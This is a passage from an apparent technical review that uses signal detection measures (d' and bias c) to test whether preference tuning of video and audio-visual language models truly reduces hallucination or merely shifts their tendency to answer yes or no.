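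An experiment with different amounts of training data fits a quick change in bias. With 5,000 examples, LLaVA-Video's pair score on VideoHallucer rose from 50.0% to 53.7%, but its scores on TVBench and Video-MME, two multiple-choice tests, did not improve. With 20,000 examples, the pair score reached 55.7% and the multiple-choice scores rose by 0.9 and 0.5 points. Most of the gain in the pair score therefore came before any sign of better understanding on the multiple-choice tests. VideoHallucer could also be more sensitive than those tests to what the model had learned.

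The gain for LLaVA-Video did not appear when another group tested the model. *VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports pair scores of 51.4% for the untuned model, 51.3% with RRPO and 51.3% with TPO, an earlier method that combines DPO with supervised training. Sarkar and Etemad had measured 50.6% for TPO, so the two groups roughly agree about the untuned model and TPO but differ by more than four points on RRPO. Differences in the number of frames or the prompt may explain the gap. If so, the gain is weak evidence of better perception.

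### Better captions with the same yes/no score

Preference training can also change what a model writes about a video while leaving its yes/no score almost unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained three models on 125,000 pairs of captions about people's limb movements. Each rejected caption was a copy of the correct one with a particular kind of error, such as swapping the left and right hands or inventing an action. The rejected captions were mostly as detailed as the correct ones, so the training did little to reward leaving out detail.

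The researchers compared standard DPO with four variants, including their own, GM-DPO, which penalizes serious errors more heavily. For Qwen3-8B, a weighted rate of false statements about movements was 18.8% with DPO and 14.8% with GM-DPO, and the captions were about the same length. On POPE, accuracy was 89.37% with DPO and 89.40% with GM-DPO, and all five methods were within 0.05 points of one another.

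POPE's questions are about objects in still images, so it may not measure what the training improved. The comparison also leaves out POPE scores for the untuned models, and all five methods could have shifted those scores by a similar amount. Still, a developer who looked only at POPE would have missed that false statements about movement fell by about a fifth.

### Reasoning training and a stronger lean towards yes

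Training does not always make a video model more inclined to say no. Video-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with reinforcement learning to reason about videos before answering. This differs from preference tuning with DPO, but it raises the same question about what a changed score means. Gong and colleagues tested both models on VideoHallucer.

| Model | Basic | Hallucinated | Pairs | d' | c |
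|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 49.6% | 1.15 | −0.09 |
| Video-R1 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% | 1.02 | −0.37 |

Video-R1 scored seven points lower on pairs. The difference in c is more than five standard errors, so the stronger lean towards yes is well established. The difference in d' is only a little over one standard error, which is too small to establish a loss of discrimination. If errors were independent, the change in c would account for roughly three of the seven points.

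Video-R1 did better than Qwen2.5-VL on several tests of general ability. Its accuracy was 35.3% against 32.2% on CG-Bench, which asks about long videos, and 75.4% against 73.0% on NExT-GQA. Someone who saw only these tests would conclude that reasoning training had helped the model, whereas the VideoHallucer pairs alone would suggest that it had damaged it.

The lean towards yes may extend to free descriptions. ARGUS scores descriptions for invented and missing content, with lower scores being better. Video-R1 scored 66.2 for hallucination, compared with 51.2 for Qwen2.5-VL. It also scored slightly worse for omissions, at 83.6 against 81.6, so it did not invent more just because it covered more of the video. These results come from one trained model, and the two models may have received different numbers of frames, so the results do not establish that reasoning training generally increases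 hallucination.

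## What the scores of preference-tuned audio and audio-visual models show

OmniDPO, a preference-tuning method for omni-modal models, lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's yes rate on AVHBench by an average of 16.96 percentage points. *OmniDPO* presents this drop as a sign that the model resists hallucination better. A lower yes rate shows this only if the model still accepts true claims, which readers can check from the published precision and recall.

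### OmniDPO's training pairs and results

The training data has 9,141 preference pairs based on 1,076 captioned videos. In some pairs, called response contrasts, both responses come from Qwen2.5-VL, which can't process sound. It writes the preferred response using the video and Qwen2-Audio's written description of the soundtrack, and the rejected response without that description. Any sound that Qwen2-Audio wrongly reports can therefore end up in a preferred response.

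The other pairs are media contrasts, in which the altered copy has random noise in the picture or the sound. Like cropping or muting, noise mostly removes evidence, so these pairs can also push the model towards answering no. OmniDPO also has a "text-only" version, trained for comparison on response contrasts alone.

On AVHBench's questions about sounds and sights, recall is the hit rate, and because half the claims are true,

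false-alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision) / precision

The last three columns of the table follow from the published figures.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Yes rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about sounds** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untuned | 67.6% | 60.8% | 98.8% | 81.2% | 63.6% | 1.90 | −1.30 |
| With text-only DPO | 68.7% | 62.4% | 94.0% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 1.39 | −0.86 |
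| With OmniDPO | 77.5% | 70.4% | 94.9% | 67.4% | 39.9% | 1.89 | −0.69 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, untuned | 72.8% | 70.4% | 78.6% | 55.6% | 33.0% | 1.23 | −0.18 |
| With text-only DPO | 74.7% | 72.8% | 78.9% | 54.5% | 29.5% | 1.34 | −0.13 |
| With OmniDPO | 76.7% | 74.7% | 80.7% | 54.0% | 27.3% | 1.47 | −0.13 |
| **Questions about sights** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untuned | 74.1% | 68.7% | 88.6% | 64.4% | 40.3% | 1.45 | −0.48 |
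| With text-only DPO | 71.7% | 67.7% | 83.0% | 58.2% | 39.6% | 1.22 | −0.35 |
| With OmniDPO | 84.4% | 88.9% | 78.7% | 44.3% | 9.9% | 2.09 | +0.25 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, untuned | 74.7% | 72.8% | 78.8% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 1.34 | −0.13 |
| With text-only DPO | 76.1% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 52.6% | 26.8% | 1.42 | −0.09 |
| With OmniDPO | 76.9% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 54.3% | 27.5% | 1.48 | −0.14 |

On sounds, OmniDPO made Qwen2.5-Omni stricter but left d' unchanged. With the tuned model's c and no other change, the untuned model would have scored 77.6%, almost the same as the tuned model's 77.5%. With no bias, it would have scored about 83%, so a larger shift would have helped more. This calculation assumes equal variances, which matters when a hit rate is close to 99%. If the ratio were instead 0.6, as in the baggage study, discrimination would have fallen with tuning. It would have risen if false claims varied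 more than true ones.

The same training did improve discrimination on sights. Removing the untuned model's bias could have raised its accuracy to about 77% at most, well below the tuned model's 84.4%. The rise in d' is about five standard errors. But the yes rate fell to 44%, though 50% of the claims are true, and the model now rejects 21% of the true claims, up from 11%. So part of the drop that *OmniDPO* counts as resistance is a new bias towards answering no.

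MiniCPM's accuracy rose by four points, compared with ten for Qwen2.5-Omni. MiniCPM's smaller gain is stronger evidence that a model became better at judging sounds, because its yes rate hardly changed while its d' on sounds rose by about three standard errors.

Text-only DPO shows how misleading accuracy can be. On sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose by a point while its d' fell by half a unit, because a weaker yes-bias made up for poorer discrimination. (The printed yes rates for this version are three to four points lower than its precision and recall imply, so they may be wrong.)

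The developers also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with each media contrast on its own. The noisy-sound contrast alone raised accuracy on questions about sounds to 76.7%, nearly as high as the full method, but left d' at about 1.9. On questions about sights, it raised d' from 1.45 to about 1.75, and the noisy-picture contrast alone raised it to about 1.9. The noisy-sound contrast was meant to make the model use the audio, but it improved discrimination only on sights. On sounds, it made the model less ready to answer yes.

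The results on CMM are more favourable. Averaged over its six groups, Qwen2.5-Omni's hit rate rose from 91.7% to 93.3% and its false-alarm rate fell from about 29% to 25%. MiniCPM's hit rate rose from 88.1% to 91.0%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 31%. In both models d' rose by 0.2 to 0.3 and c stayed the same, so this gain is not a change in bias. Text-only DPO produced more than half of the gain in each model. In the group where the picture suggests a false sound, text-only DPO did slightly better than OmniDPO on Qwen2.5-Omni, with the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 34% rather than 36.5%.

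### The same model in another group's tests

*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) compares a new method of the same name with DPO and OmniDPO, both retrained on the paper's own data. That data has 18,112 preference samples, just over half of them yes/no questions about whether something is visible or audible. MoD-DPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. For a question about sound, one term trains the model to keep its answer when the picture is corrupted, and the other trains it to change its answer when the sound is corrupted. For a question about the picture, sound and picture switch roles. A further version, MoD-DPO++, penalizes responses to which the model would assign a high probability from the question alone.

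The paper uses nonstandard labels for its AVHBench scores, with "precision" meaning accuracy on the true claims and "recall" meaning accuracy on the false ones. The table converts both for Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Questions | Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | Untuned | 94.9% | 40.2% | 77.4% | 1.89 | −0.69 |
| Sounds | DPO | 93.5% | 34.2% | 79.7% | 1.92 | −0.55 |
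| Sounds | OmniDPO | 86.4% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 1.78 | −0.21 |
| Sounds | MoD-DPO++ | 93.8% | 27.0% | 83.4% | 2.15 | −0.46 |
| Sights | Untuned | 76.8% | 8.5% | 84.2% | 2.11 | +0.32 |
| Sights | DPO | 75.4% | 6.7% | 84.4% | 2.19 | +0.41 |
| Sights | OmniDPO | 75.6% | 4.9% | 85.3% | 2.34 | +0.48 |
| Sights | MoD-DPO++ | 86.4% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 2.38 | +0.09 |

The untuned model in these tests scored almost the same as the OmniDPO-tuned model did in the original paper. For questions about sounds, both accepted 94.9% of the true claims and about 40% of the false ones. For questions about sights, both had a d' of about 2.1 and leaned towards answering no. Different prompts, settings or programs for reading replies could explain this match. If the OmniDPO paper tested both versions in the same way, the gain it reported may still be a real effect of training. But training may have fixed a weakness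 that appears only under certain test conditions.

Retrained OmniDPO again raised accuracy on sounds, by 3.4 points, but its discrimination (d') did not improve and fell by 0.11, about one standard error. MoD-DPO++ raised d' on sounds by 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.30 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, both more than twice the standard error. It cut false alarms while losing almost no hits.

Some of that gain may come from training on similar questions, because the training set uses nearly the same question templates as AVHBench and sorts objects into similar categories. That similarity alone can't explain the lead over DPO and OmniDPO, which were trained on the same questions for four times as many epochs. But Chaubey and colleagues appear to have used AVHBench and CMM to choose the strengths of MoD-DPO's extra terms, which would favour their method.

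### Training with another clip's soundtrack

Noise leaves a soundtrack roughly in line with the picture. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) instead replace the soundtrack with one from another clip, so that the picture suggests the wrong sounds. They wanted to correct a weakness they had measured in Video-LLaMA2, whose accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sounds fell from 76.8% to 74.0% as they gave it more video frames.

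Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization, starts from 5,000 captioned clips. (They shorten its name to ACPO, but it is unrelated to the image method of that name.) GPT-5 splits each caption into what a viewer could see and what a listener could hear. The method then uses two kinds of pair:

- In a response contrast, the model receives one clip's video with another clip's sound and has to describe what it hears. The preferred response describes the actual sound, and the rejected one describes the picture.
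- In a media contrast, the response is the clip's full caption. Training makes it more likely with the original soundtrack than with the replacement.

Baid and colleagues mix these with the kinds of pairs used in OmniDPO, in a ratio of 60 to 40. In Video-LLaMA2, they train only the layer that passes sound to the language model. They also retrain the competing methods on this model. The table shows results for AVHBench's questions about sounds. The rates for the last two models are rough estimates from accuracy and F1.

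| Model and training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2, untuned | 88.5% | 40.5% | 74.0% | 1.44 | −0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | 31.2% | 76.2% | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| DPO | 88.9% | 37.0% | 76.0% | 1.55 | −0.44 |
| OmniDPO | 81.6% | 24.9% | 78.4% | 1.58 | −0.11 |
| Audio-contrastive | 82.8% | 23.1% | 79.9% | 1.68 | −0.11 |
| video-SALMONN-2, untuned | 43% | 17% | 63.2% | 0.8 | +0.6 |
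| Audio-contrastive | 79% | 41% | 68.8% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untuned | 99% | 65% | 66.7% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| Audio-contrastive | 98% | 60% | 69.3% | 1.9 | −1.2 |

Video-LLaMA2's accuracy rose by six points, and a change in bias accounts for a little over two of them. Better discrimination accounts for the rest if variances are equal, and d' rose by nearly three standard errors. With the baggage study's ratio instead, discrimination would have risen by only 0.05. The lead over retrained OmniDPO could be due to chance.

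Of the other two models, Qwen2.5-Omni became slightly stricter about answering yes but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Video-SALMONN-2 got better at telling them apart, but it went from leaning towards no to leaning towards yes, and its false-alarm rate, the share of false claims it accepted, more than doubled. Baid and colleagues conclude that training reduced hallucination in both models. For video-SALMONN-2, accuracy and F1 support that conclusion, but the false-alarm rate does not.

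CMM helps show where Video-LLaMA2 improved. In the group where the picture suggests a false sound, the false-alarm rate fell from 35.5% to 18%, while the hit rate fell from 82% to 80.5%. In the group with sound alone, d' stayed at 2.1. The model seems to have become better at ignoring a misleading picture, but not at recognizing sounds on their own.

Training on mismatched clips was not enough by itself to produce these results. When Baid and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on captions of clips with swapped sound, accuracy on questions about sounds stayed at 74.0%. The model lost most of its yes-bias, but its d' fell to about 1.3, which cancelled the benefit. Accuracy on questions about sights fell from 77.2% to 64.3%.

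### Describing swapped sound

Baid and colleagues also tested captions, where a lean towards yes or no can't directly change the score. They chose 400 clips with distinct sounds and made a second version of each with a plausible soundtrack from elsewhere. Every model received picture and sound together and had to describe only one. For example, the soundtrack for a video of frogs had a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The audio-contrastive version of Video-LLaMA2 described the speech and the meowing, while the other versions described croaking.

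The researchers scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with a reference and gives more weight to rarer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references. The researchers checked a tenth of them and found 95% of those accurate.

| Training of Video-LLaMA2 | Sound captions, original clips | Sound captions, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27.9 | 13.1 |
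| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Audio-contrastive | 43.6 | 30.6 |

Some of the gain probably comes from style, because the audio-contrastive training rewards short descriptions of sound with no visual detail, like the references. But if style had raised both scores in the same proportion, the score with swapped sound would have reached only about 20. The additional gain suggests that the model relied more on the sound when the picture didn't match it. This is stronger evidence of better use of sound than the AVHBench result, although it comes from one model and one training run.

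Scores for descriptions of the picture changed little on the same measure, falling from 28.5 to 27.6 on original clips and staying at 29.7 on clips with swapped sound. On METEOR, a second measure of caption quality, they fell by two to three points.

### Training audio-only models on absent sounds

Few studies of audio-only models report what training does to true and false claims separately. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) applied mDPO to Qwen2-Audio. This image method uses a response contrast, a media contrast and an anchor. They altered the sound by silencing it, reversing it, adding noise or removing some frequencies. Accuracy on the sound questions that Kuan and Lee published in 2024 rose from 55.6% to 83.0% with reversed sound, and to between 79% and 81% with the other alterations.

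Accuracy alone can't show how much of this gain comes from a change in bias. The split depends heavily on how often the untuned model said yes. Kuan and Lee had measured a yes rate of 92% for Qwen2-Audio. On a balanced test, a model with that yes rate and an accuracy of 55.6% has a d' of about 0.9 and would score only 67% without bias. Most of the gain would then have to come from better discrimination. At the same accuracy, a yes rate of 94% would give a d' of about 1.5 and an unbiased score of about 77%. A yes rate of 94.3% would give a d' of about 1.9, and removing the bias could then account for the entire gain.

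The model was also trained and tested on the same collection of questions. On a multiple-choice test, which avoids yes-bias, Qwen2-Audio rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. Most of the improvement came from learning which answers were right, and the altered sound contributed little. In validation runs, the full method scored 71.4%, and the version without the media contrast scored 68.9%.

Supervised training gives a clearer result. In *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, Kuan and Lee (2025) connected a frozen language model to a frozen sound encoder and trained only the adapter between them. The language model generated the training texts from captions and labels. Some texts listed sounds in the recording, and others listed absent sounds, such as a barking dog in a recording of a woman talking near running water. One version of the adapter was trained only on texts about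 present sounds. Another was trained on the same total number of texts, split equally between the two kinds. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from accuracy and yes rate, assuming a balanced test.

| Author of the texts | Training texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Present sounds only | 91% | 59% | 66.3% | 74.8% |
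| The model itself | Present and absent sounds | 91% | 36% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Present sounds only | 99% | 98% | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Present and absent sounds | 83% | 77% | 52.6% | 80.0% |

When the model learned about absent sounds from its own texts, its false-alarm rate fell by 23 points without a drop in its hit rate, and d' rose from about 1.1 to 1.7. When it learned from texts by Gemini, its yes rate fell more, by 19 points rather than 11, but it remained close to chance. A developer comparing only yes rates would therefore have chosen the worse version.

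### Why the starting point matters

OmniDPO raised Qwen2.5-Omni's c by about 0.6 on questions about sounds. The effect of such a shift depends on the model's starting c. The table applies the shift to hypothetical models whose d' stays at 1.9.

| Starting bias | c before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lean towards yes | −1.3 → −0.7 | 68% | 78% |
| None | 0 → +0.6 | 83% | 79% |
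| Lean towards no | +0.5 → +1.1 | 80% | 71% |

A paper that tests only models with a strong yes-bias can therefore report large gains from a method that would harm other models. A single model can also have both biases. In Chaubey and colleagues' tests, untuned Qwen2.5-Omni leaned towards yes on questions about sounds and towards no on questions about sights. OmniDPO shifted its answers about sights further towards no. That shift alone would have lowered accuracy by more than a point, but better discrimination raised accuracy by more than the shift lowered it.

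A model biased toward no can also gain accuracy by answering yes more often. On AVHBench's third set of questions, about whether sound and picture match, untuned Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes for only 9.8% of matching clips and 0.4% of mismatched ones. After MoD-DPO++, those rates rose to 43.3% and 4.0%, and accuracy rose from 54.7% to 69.7%. A greater tendency to answer yes would account for about 12 of those 15 points.

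When a model gives almost the same answer every time, its answers may also not show whether a shift in bias could improve its accuracy. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, tested models on original videos and on copies with the sound muted. Qwen3-Omni was right about 95.1% of the originals and none of the muted copies. Becoming stricter about reporting sound would help it only if its internal scores still differed between the two, which its answers don't show. Wen and colleagues build preference pairs from muted clips in which the preferred response always reports silence. A model could learn from these pairs alone to deny sounds in general, so its accuracy on muted clips after training should be read alongside its accuracy on the originals.

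## Tests of whether training changed what a model perceives

Estimates of d' and c from published rates depend on assumptions about how evidence varies between questions. Researchers who can run a model before and after training can use tests that need fewer assumptions.

### Adding a constant to the untuned model's scores

Testers can make a model say yes more or less often without retraining it. For each question, they add the same number b to the untuned model's gap, log P(yes) − log P(no), and count the answer as yes if the result is above zero. They choose b so that the shifted model says yes as often as the tuned one, and compare the accuracy of the two. If training only added a constant to the gap, the two models will give the same answer to every question and be equally accurate.

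Any remaining gain is easy to interpret. On a balanced test,

hit rate = yes rate + accuracy − 50%

false-alarm rate = yes rate − accuracy + 50%

If the yes rates match and the tuned model is three points more accurate, its acceptance rate is three points higher for true claims and three points lower for false ones. A constant moves both rates in the same direction, so it cannot produce this result. The comparison works whether or not the evidence is normally distributed with equal variances.

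Lee ran a control of this kind on preference-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and almost no advantage remained. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on three methods that correct the same model's answers without training. Each method subtracts the scores the model gives under worse conditions, much as Hsu and colleagues subtract the scores for silence. VCD uses a noisy picture, ICD a misleading instruction, and SID only the least informative parts of the picture. Bendre and colleagues replaced each method's corrections with their average, so that the method applied the same correction to all 9,000 POPE questions.

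| Method | Accuracy with no correction | With the method | With its average correction | With the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| ICD | 85.5% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| SID | 85.5% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

For VCD and SID, the average correction did better than the method itself, so varying the correction from picture to picture made the results worse. VCD raised the hit rate from 77% to 83%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 13%. Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant using the test questions themselves. This favours the constant, but only slightly, because they fitted just one number to 9,000 questions.

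*The Mirage of Performance Gains* describes a cruder control, which changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differed by less than a set amount. If the two probabilities add up to one, this is the same as adding a constant to the gap. This control raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's random questions from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD. Another control added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. It needs no access to scores, so it would also work with closed models. It raised the accuracy of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 86.7% to 90.2%, one point higher than VCD.

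A single constant can miss a change in bias that differs between kinds of question. If training removed a bias towards yes on questions about sounds and a bias towards no on questions about sights, the overall yes rate could stay the same, and the whole gain in accuracy would look like better perception. Testers can avoid this by matching the yes rate separately for each kind of question.

### Counting the answers that changed

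If training lowers the score for "yes" relative to "no" by the same amount on every question, answers can change from "yes" to "no" but not from "no" to "yes". Corrections in both directions therefore suggest more than a uniform shift. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* recommends that papers report how many right answers a method turns into wrong ones.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni first with DMC-Repair, which teaches a model to answer questions about sound from the audio, and then with reinforcement learning. They counted the answers that changed in each direction, a method that works for any kind of training, though neither step here is preference tuning. On AVHBench's questions about sounds, 69% of the answers that changed from no to yes were correct after training, as were 64% of those that changed from yes to no.

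The table shows the model at each stage. The false-alarm rates, d' and c follow from the published accuracies.

| Stage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Yes rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 25% | 61.9% | 37% | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| After DMC-Repair | 62% | 26% | 67.7% | 44% | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 75% | 29% | 73.2% | 52% | 1.2 | −0.1 |

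These figures imply that about 540 answers changed from no to yes and about 195 from yes to no. Adding a constant that raised the yes rate by the same amount would have changed about 340 answers, all from no to yes, and only slightly more than half of those changes would have been correct. Accuracy would have risen by less than one point instead of eleven.

Chance can also change answers in both directions, because training moves individual scores up and down a little. This mainly happens on questions where the model was nearly undecided, and on those either answer is right about half the time. Changes from yes to no were right 64% of the time, about four standard errors above half, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

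Ma and Lin conclude that the yes rate rose mainly because the model got better at detecting audible objects, rather than because of a general preference for yes. The accuracy figures support the claim of better detection, and the final model has almost no bias. But if variances are equal, better discrimination alone would have raised the yes rate only from 37% to about 39%, because false alarms would have fallen as hits rose. Most of the rise therefore came from the model losing its bias towards no, although better discrimination explains nearly all the gain in accuracy.

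Counting changed answers has the same weakness as matching the yes rate. If training makes a model stricter about sounds and more lenient about sights, the pooled answers change in both directions, even though answers about each change in only one. Ma and Lin's counts avoid this problem because they cover only questions about sounds. Training could also teach a model which objects usually make a noise. That would correct some answers in each direction even if the model used the recording no better than before.

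### Swapping the picture and the sound

Testers can find out what an answer depends on by changing the clip and keeping the question the same. Tests with pairs of similar clips change one input at a time. Ma and Lin's test changes the picture and the sound independently.

Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?". Clip A has the picture and sound of a cello, and clip B has the picture and sound of a trumpet. The testers make all four combinations of the two pictures and two soundtracks. For each combination, they record the margin m, which is the gap between the scores for yes and no. The first letter of the subscript gives the source of the picture and the second gives the source of the sound, so m_AB is the margin for the cello picture with the trumpet sound.

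sound effect = ½ × [(m_AA − m_AB) + (m_BA − m_BB)]

picture effect = ½ × [(m_AA − m_BA) + (m_AB − m_BB)]

Shortcut Index = |picture effect| / (|sound effect| + |picture effect|)

The sound effect is the average change in the margin when only the sound changes, and the picture effect is the average change when only the picture changes. A model that answers from the sound alone has an index of 0, and one that gives both equal weight has an index of 0.5. For questions about the picture, the ideal index is 1.

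The margins in the next table are invented. The right answers follow the sound, so they are yes, no, yes and no.

| Model | m_AA | m_AB | m_BA | m_BB | Sound effect | Picture effect | Index | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| After a constant lean of −2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 of 4 |
| After learning to follow the sound | 3 | −2 | 2 | −3 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 4 of 4 |

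Adding the same bias to all four margins changes two answers, correcting one and making the other wrong, but the index stays at 0.5 because each bracket in the formulas subtracts one margin from another, so the bias cancels. If training had only changed the bias, the index would be unchanged.

Ma and Lin applied the test to MUSIC-AVQA, a public question set about musical performances. On questions about sound, the index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.55 for both MiniCPM-o-2.6 and the model they later repaired. The picture therefore affected these answers about as much as the sound did. Qwen2.5-Omni had an index of 0.75 on questions about the picture, which shows that the test does not automatically give 0.5.

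DMC-Repair trains the model on the same kind of four-way combination, with clips and questions that do not appear in the test. For a question about sound, the right answer is always the one the soundtrack supports. For a question about the picture, it is the one the picture supports. The loss for each combination is

loss = max(0, 1 − [score of the right answer − score of the other answer])

where the score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Every picture appears once with each right answer when the question is about sound, so the model cannot get all four combinations right by looking at the picture. A constant lean does not help either, because each answer is right for two of the four.

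Ma and Lin fixed their main predictions in advance and tested them on 128 held-out groups of questions about sound. The index fell from 0.56 to 0.22, a drop of 59.9%. When the picture and sound supported different answers, the share of generated answers that matched the sound rose by 13.7 points, from about 43% to 57%. The repaired model's answers still often matched the picture instead, but reinforcement learning raised the share matching the sound by another nine points and left the index unchanged.

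The fall in the index is better evidence against a change in bias than the 13.7-point gain. A constant bias toward one answer can raise the share of answers that follow the sound in any pair where the sound effect is already larger than the picture effect. For example, if m_BA is 3 and m_AB is 1, subtracting 2 from each gives 1 and −1, and both answers then follow the sound.

The repair also worked on everyday sounds from a collection not used in training, where the index fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The picture effect dropped from 0.85 to 0.32, but the sound effect stayed at about 1.5. Responding less to the picture was enough to raise the model's accuracy on the unaltered clips from 68% to 82%.

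Other training can raise scores without lowering the index. When Ma and Lin used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct, well-formatted answers, the picture effect grew about twice as much as the sound effect. None of the rewards they added for describing each input well removed the problem. Their paper compares DMC-Repair with preference-tuning methods such as OmniDPO only on published accuracy, so it does not show how preference tuning affects the index.

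Simpler swaps are easier to run, but answer bias still affects the results. Ra and colleagues replaced one input at a time in AVHBench clips. When they replaced the input that the question was about, so that the right answer changed, three models on average got both versions right 44.0% of the time. When the models were given only the relevant input, they got both right 59.7% of the time. Replacing the irrelevant input changed 17.0% of the answers, although the right answer was the same. A model that always says yes would never get both versions right, which is the worst possible result on the first test, but it would also never change its answer when the irrelevant input was replaced, which is the best possible result on the second, so the two figures need to be reported together.

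Computing the Shortcut Index requires the model's probabilities and pairs of clips that fit the same question. The index doesn't measure how well a model recognizes sounds, since a model that ignores the picture but confuses cellos with violas can still have an index near zero. If both effects are tiny, the index can vary widely, so researchers need to report the effects too.

### Comparing yes/no answers with free descriptions

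If training changed only a constant added to the score for yes, a model's yes/no test scores would change but its descriptions of clips would not. But a model that had become more cautious in general would leave things out of its descriptions, so testers need to compare descriptions that cover the same share of what is in the clip, as Lee did.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, VCD raised accuracy on the yes/no questions in POPE's random set, but the share of objects mentioned in captions that were not in the picture rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. Both results used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word.

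The decoding method alone can change a caption score. In Bendre and colleagues' tests, 17.3% of the objects named by LLaVA were invented when it picked words at random according to their probabilities, compared with 13.9% when the same model used greedy decoding. Preference tuning that makes a model more certain of its next word could produce a similar gain under random sampling, so a fair comparison also needs greedy captions from the model before and after tuning.

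A model's yes/no answers may improve without its descriptions improving. Ma and Lin's model was supposed to describe the sound before answering, but the starting version left the description empty in nearly every output. After DMC-Repair and reinforcement learning, its yes/no answers had improved, but it still left the description empty more than 80% of the time. The DMC-Repair loss covers only the answer, so training did little to encourage descriptions of the sound.

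Descriptions are most informative when the picture and sound disagree, because a model then can't describe the sound correctly by guessing what suits the picture. Baid and colleagues' captions of clips with swapped soundtracks are an example.

### Running the questions without the clip

If training raises a model's score even on tests without the clip, at least that part of the gain did not come from seeing or hearing better. *Omni-R1* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni with and without audio after reinforcement learning on questions about audio, and found that much of the gain came from better reasoning about the text. Training without any audio also improved the scores considerably.

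A model's perception can get worse while its reasoning scores improve. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that text-only training raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average on reasoning questions about video and sound by two points more than training on clips did, but it also made the model's perception worse. Adding a smaller amount of training on clips maintained perception and kept most of the gain in reasoning.

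The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) tested eight audio models on three benchmarks and found that they kept 60% to 72% of their full accuracy without the audio. These percentages need to be compared with guessing, because a model with 80% accuracy on a balanced yes/no test would keep 62.5% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

Measuring accuracy without the clip cannot reveal a change in answer bias. If half the claims are true and their wording gives no hint of which ones, a model scores 50% without the clip however often it says yes. If training then removes a yes-bias, accuracy with the clip rises while accuracy without it stays at 50%. Better perception would produce the same result.

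The yes/no scores are more useful here than the accuracy. If training added a constant to every gap between the yes and no scores, the gap without a clip should shift by that constant too. If that gap stays the same while answers about real clips change, training did something other than add a constant. A shift in that gap is harder to interpret, because silence is itself an unusual input. A model trained on muted clips may learn to say no to silence in particular, and its scores for silence would then be poor evidence of its bias on ordinary recordings.

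Testing Qwen2-Audio without sound could also help explain the large gain that Cosgrove and colleagues got from preference tuning on questions about whether a sound is present. It could show whether the model had learned which sounds are common in the collection that supplied both the training and test questions.

### Better use of evidence and better encoding

A model can pass all of these tests without its encoders extracting any new information from the sound or picture. Training may improve the encoders, or it may only improve how the language model uses their output.

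Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged show how much a model can improve just by making better use of what its encoders already provide. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Devils in Question Relay*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could identify from the question alone whether it needed sound or picture 99.85% of the time, yet the other input still misled it. They adjusted the model's internal state while it processed the question to give the relevant input more influence. With the encoders unchanged, this raised average accuracy across three models by up to 18 points on the parts of CMM where one input can mislead the model about the other, and it also improved descriptions of mismatched clips.

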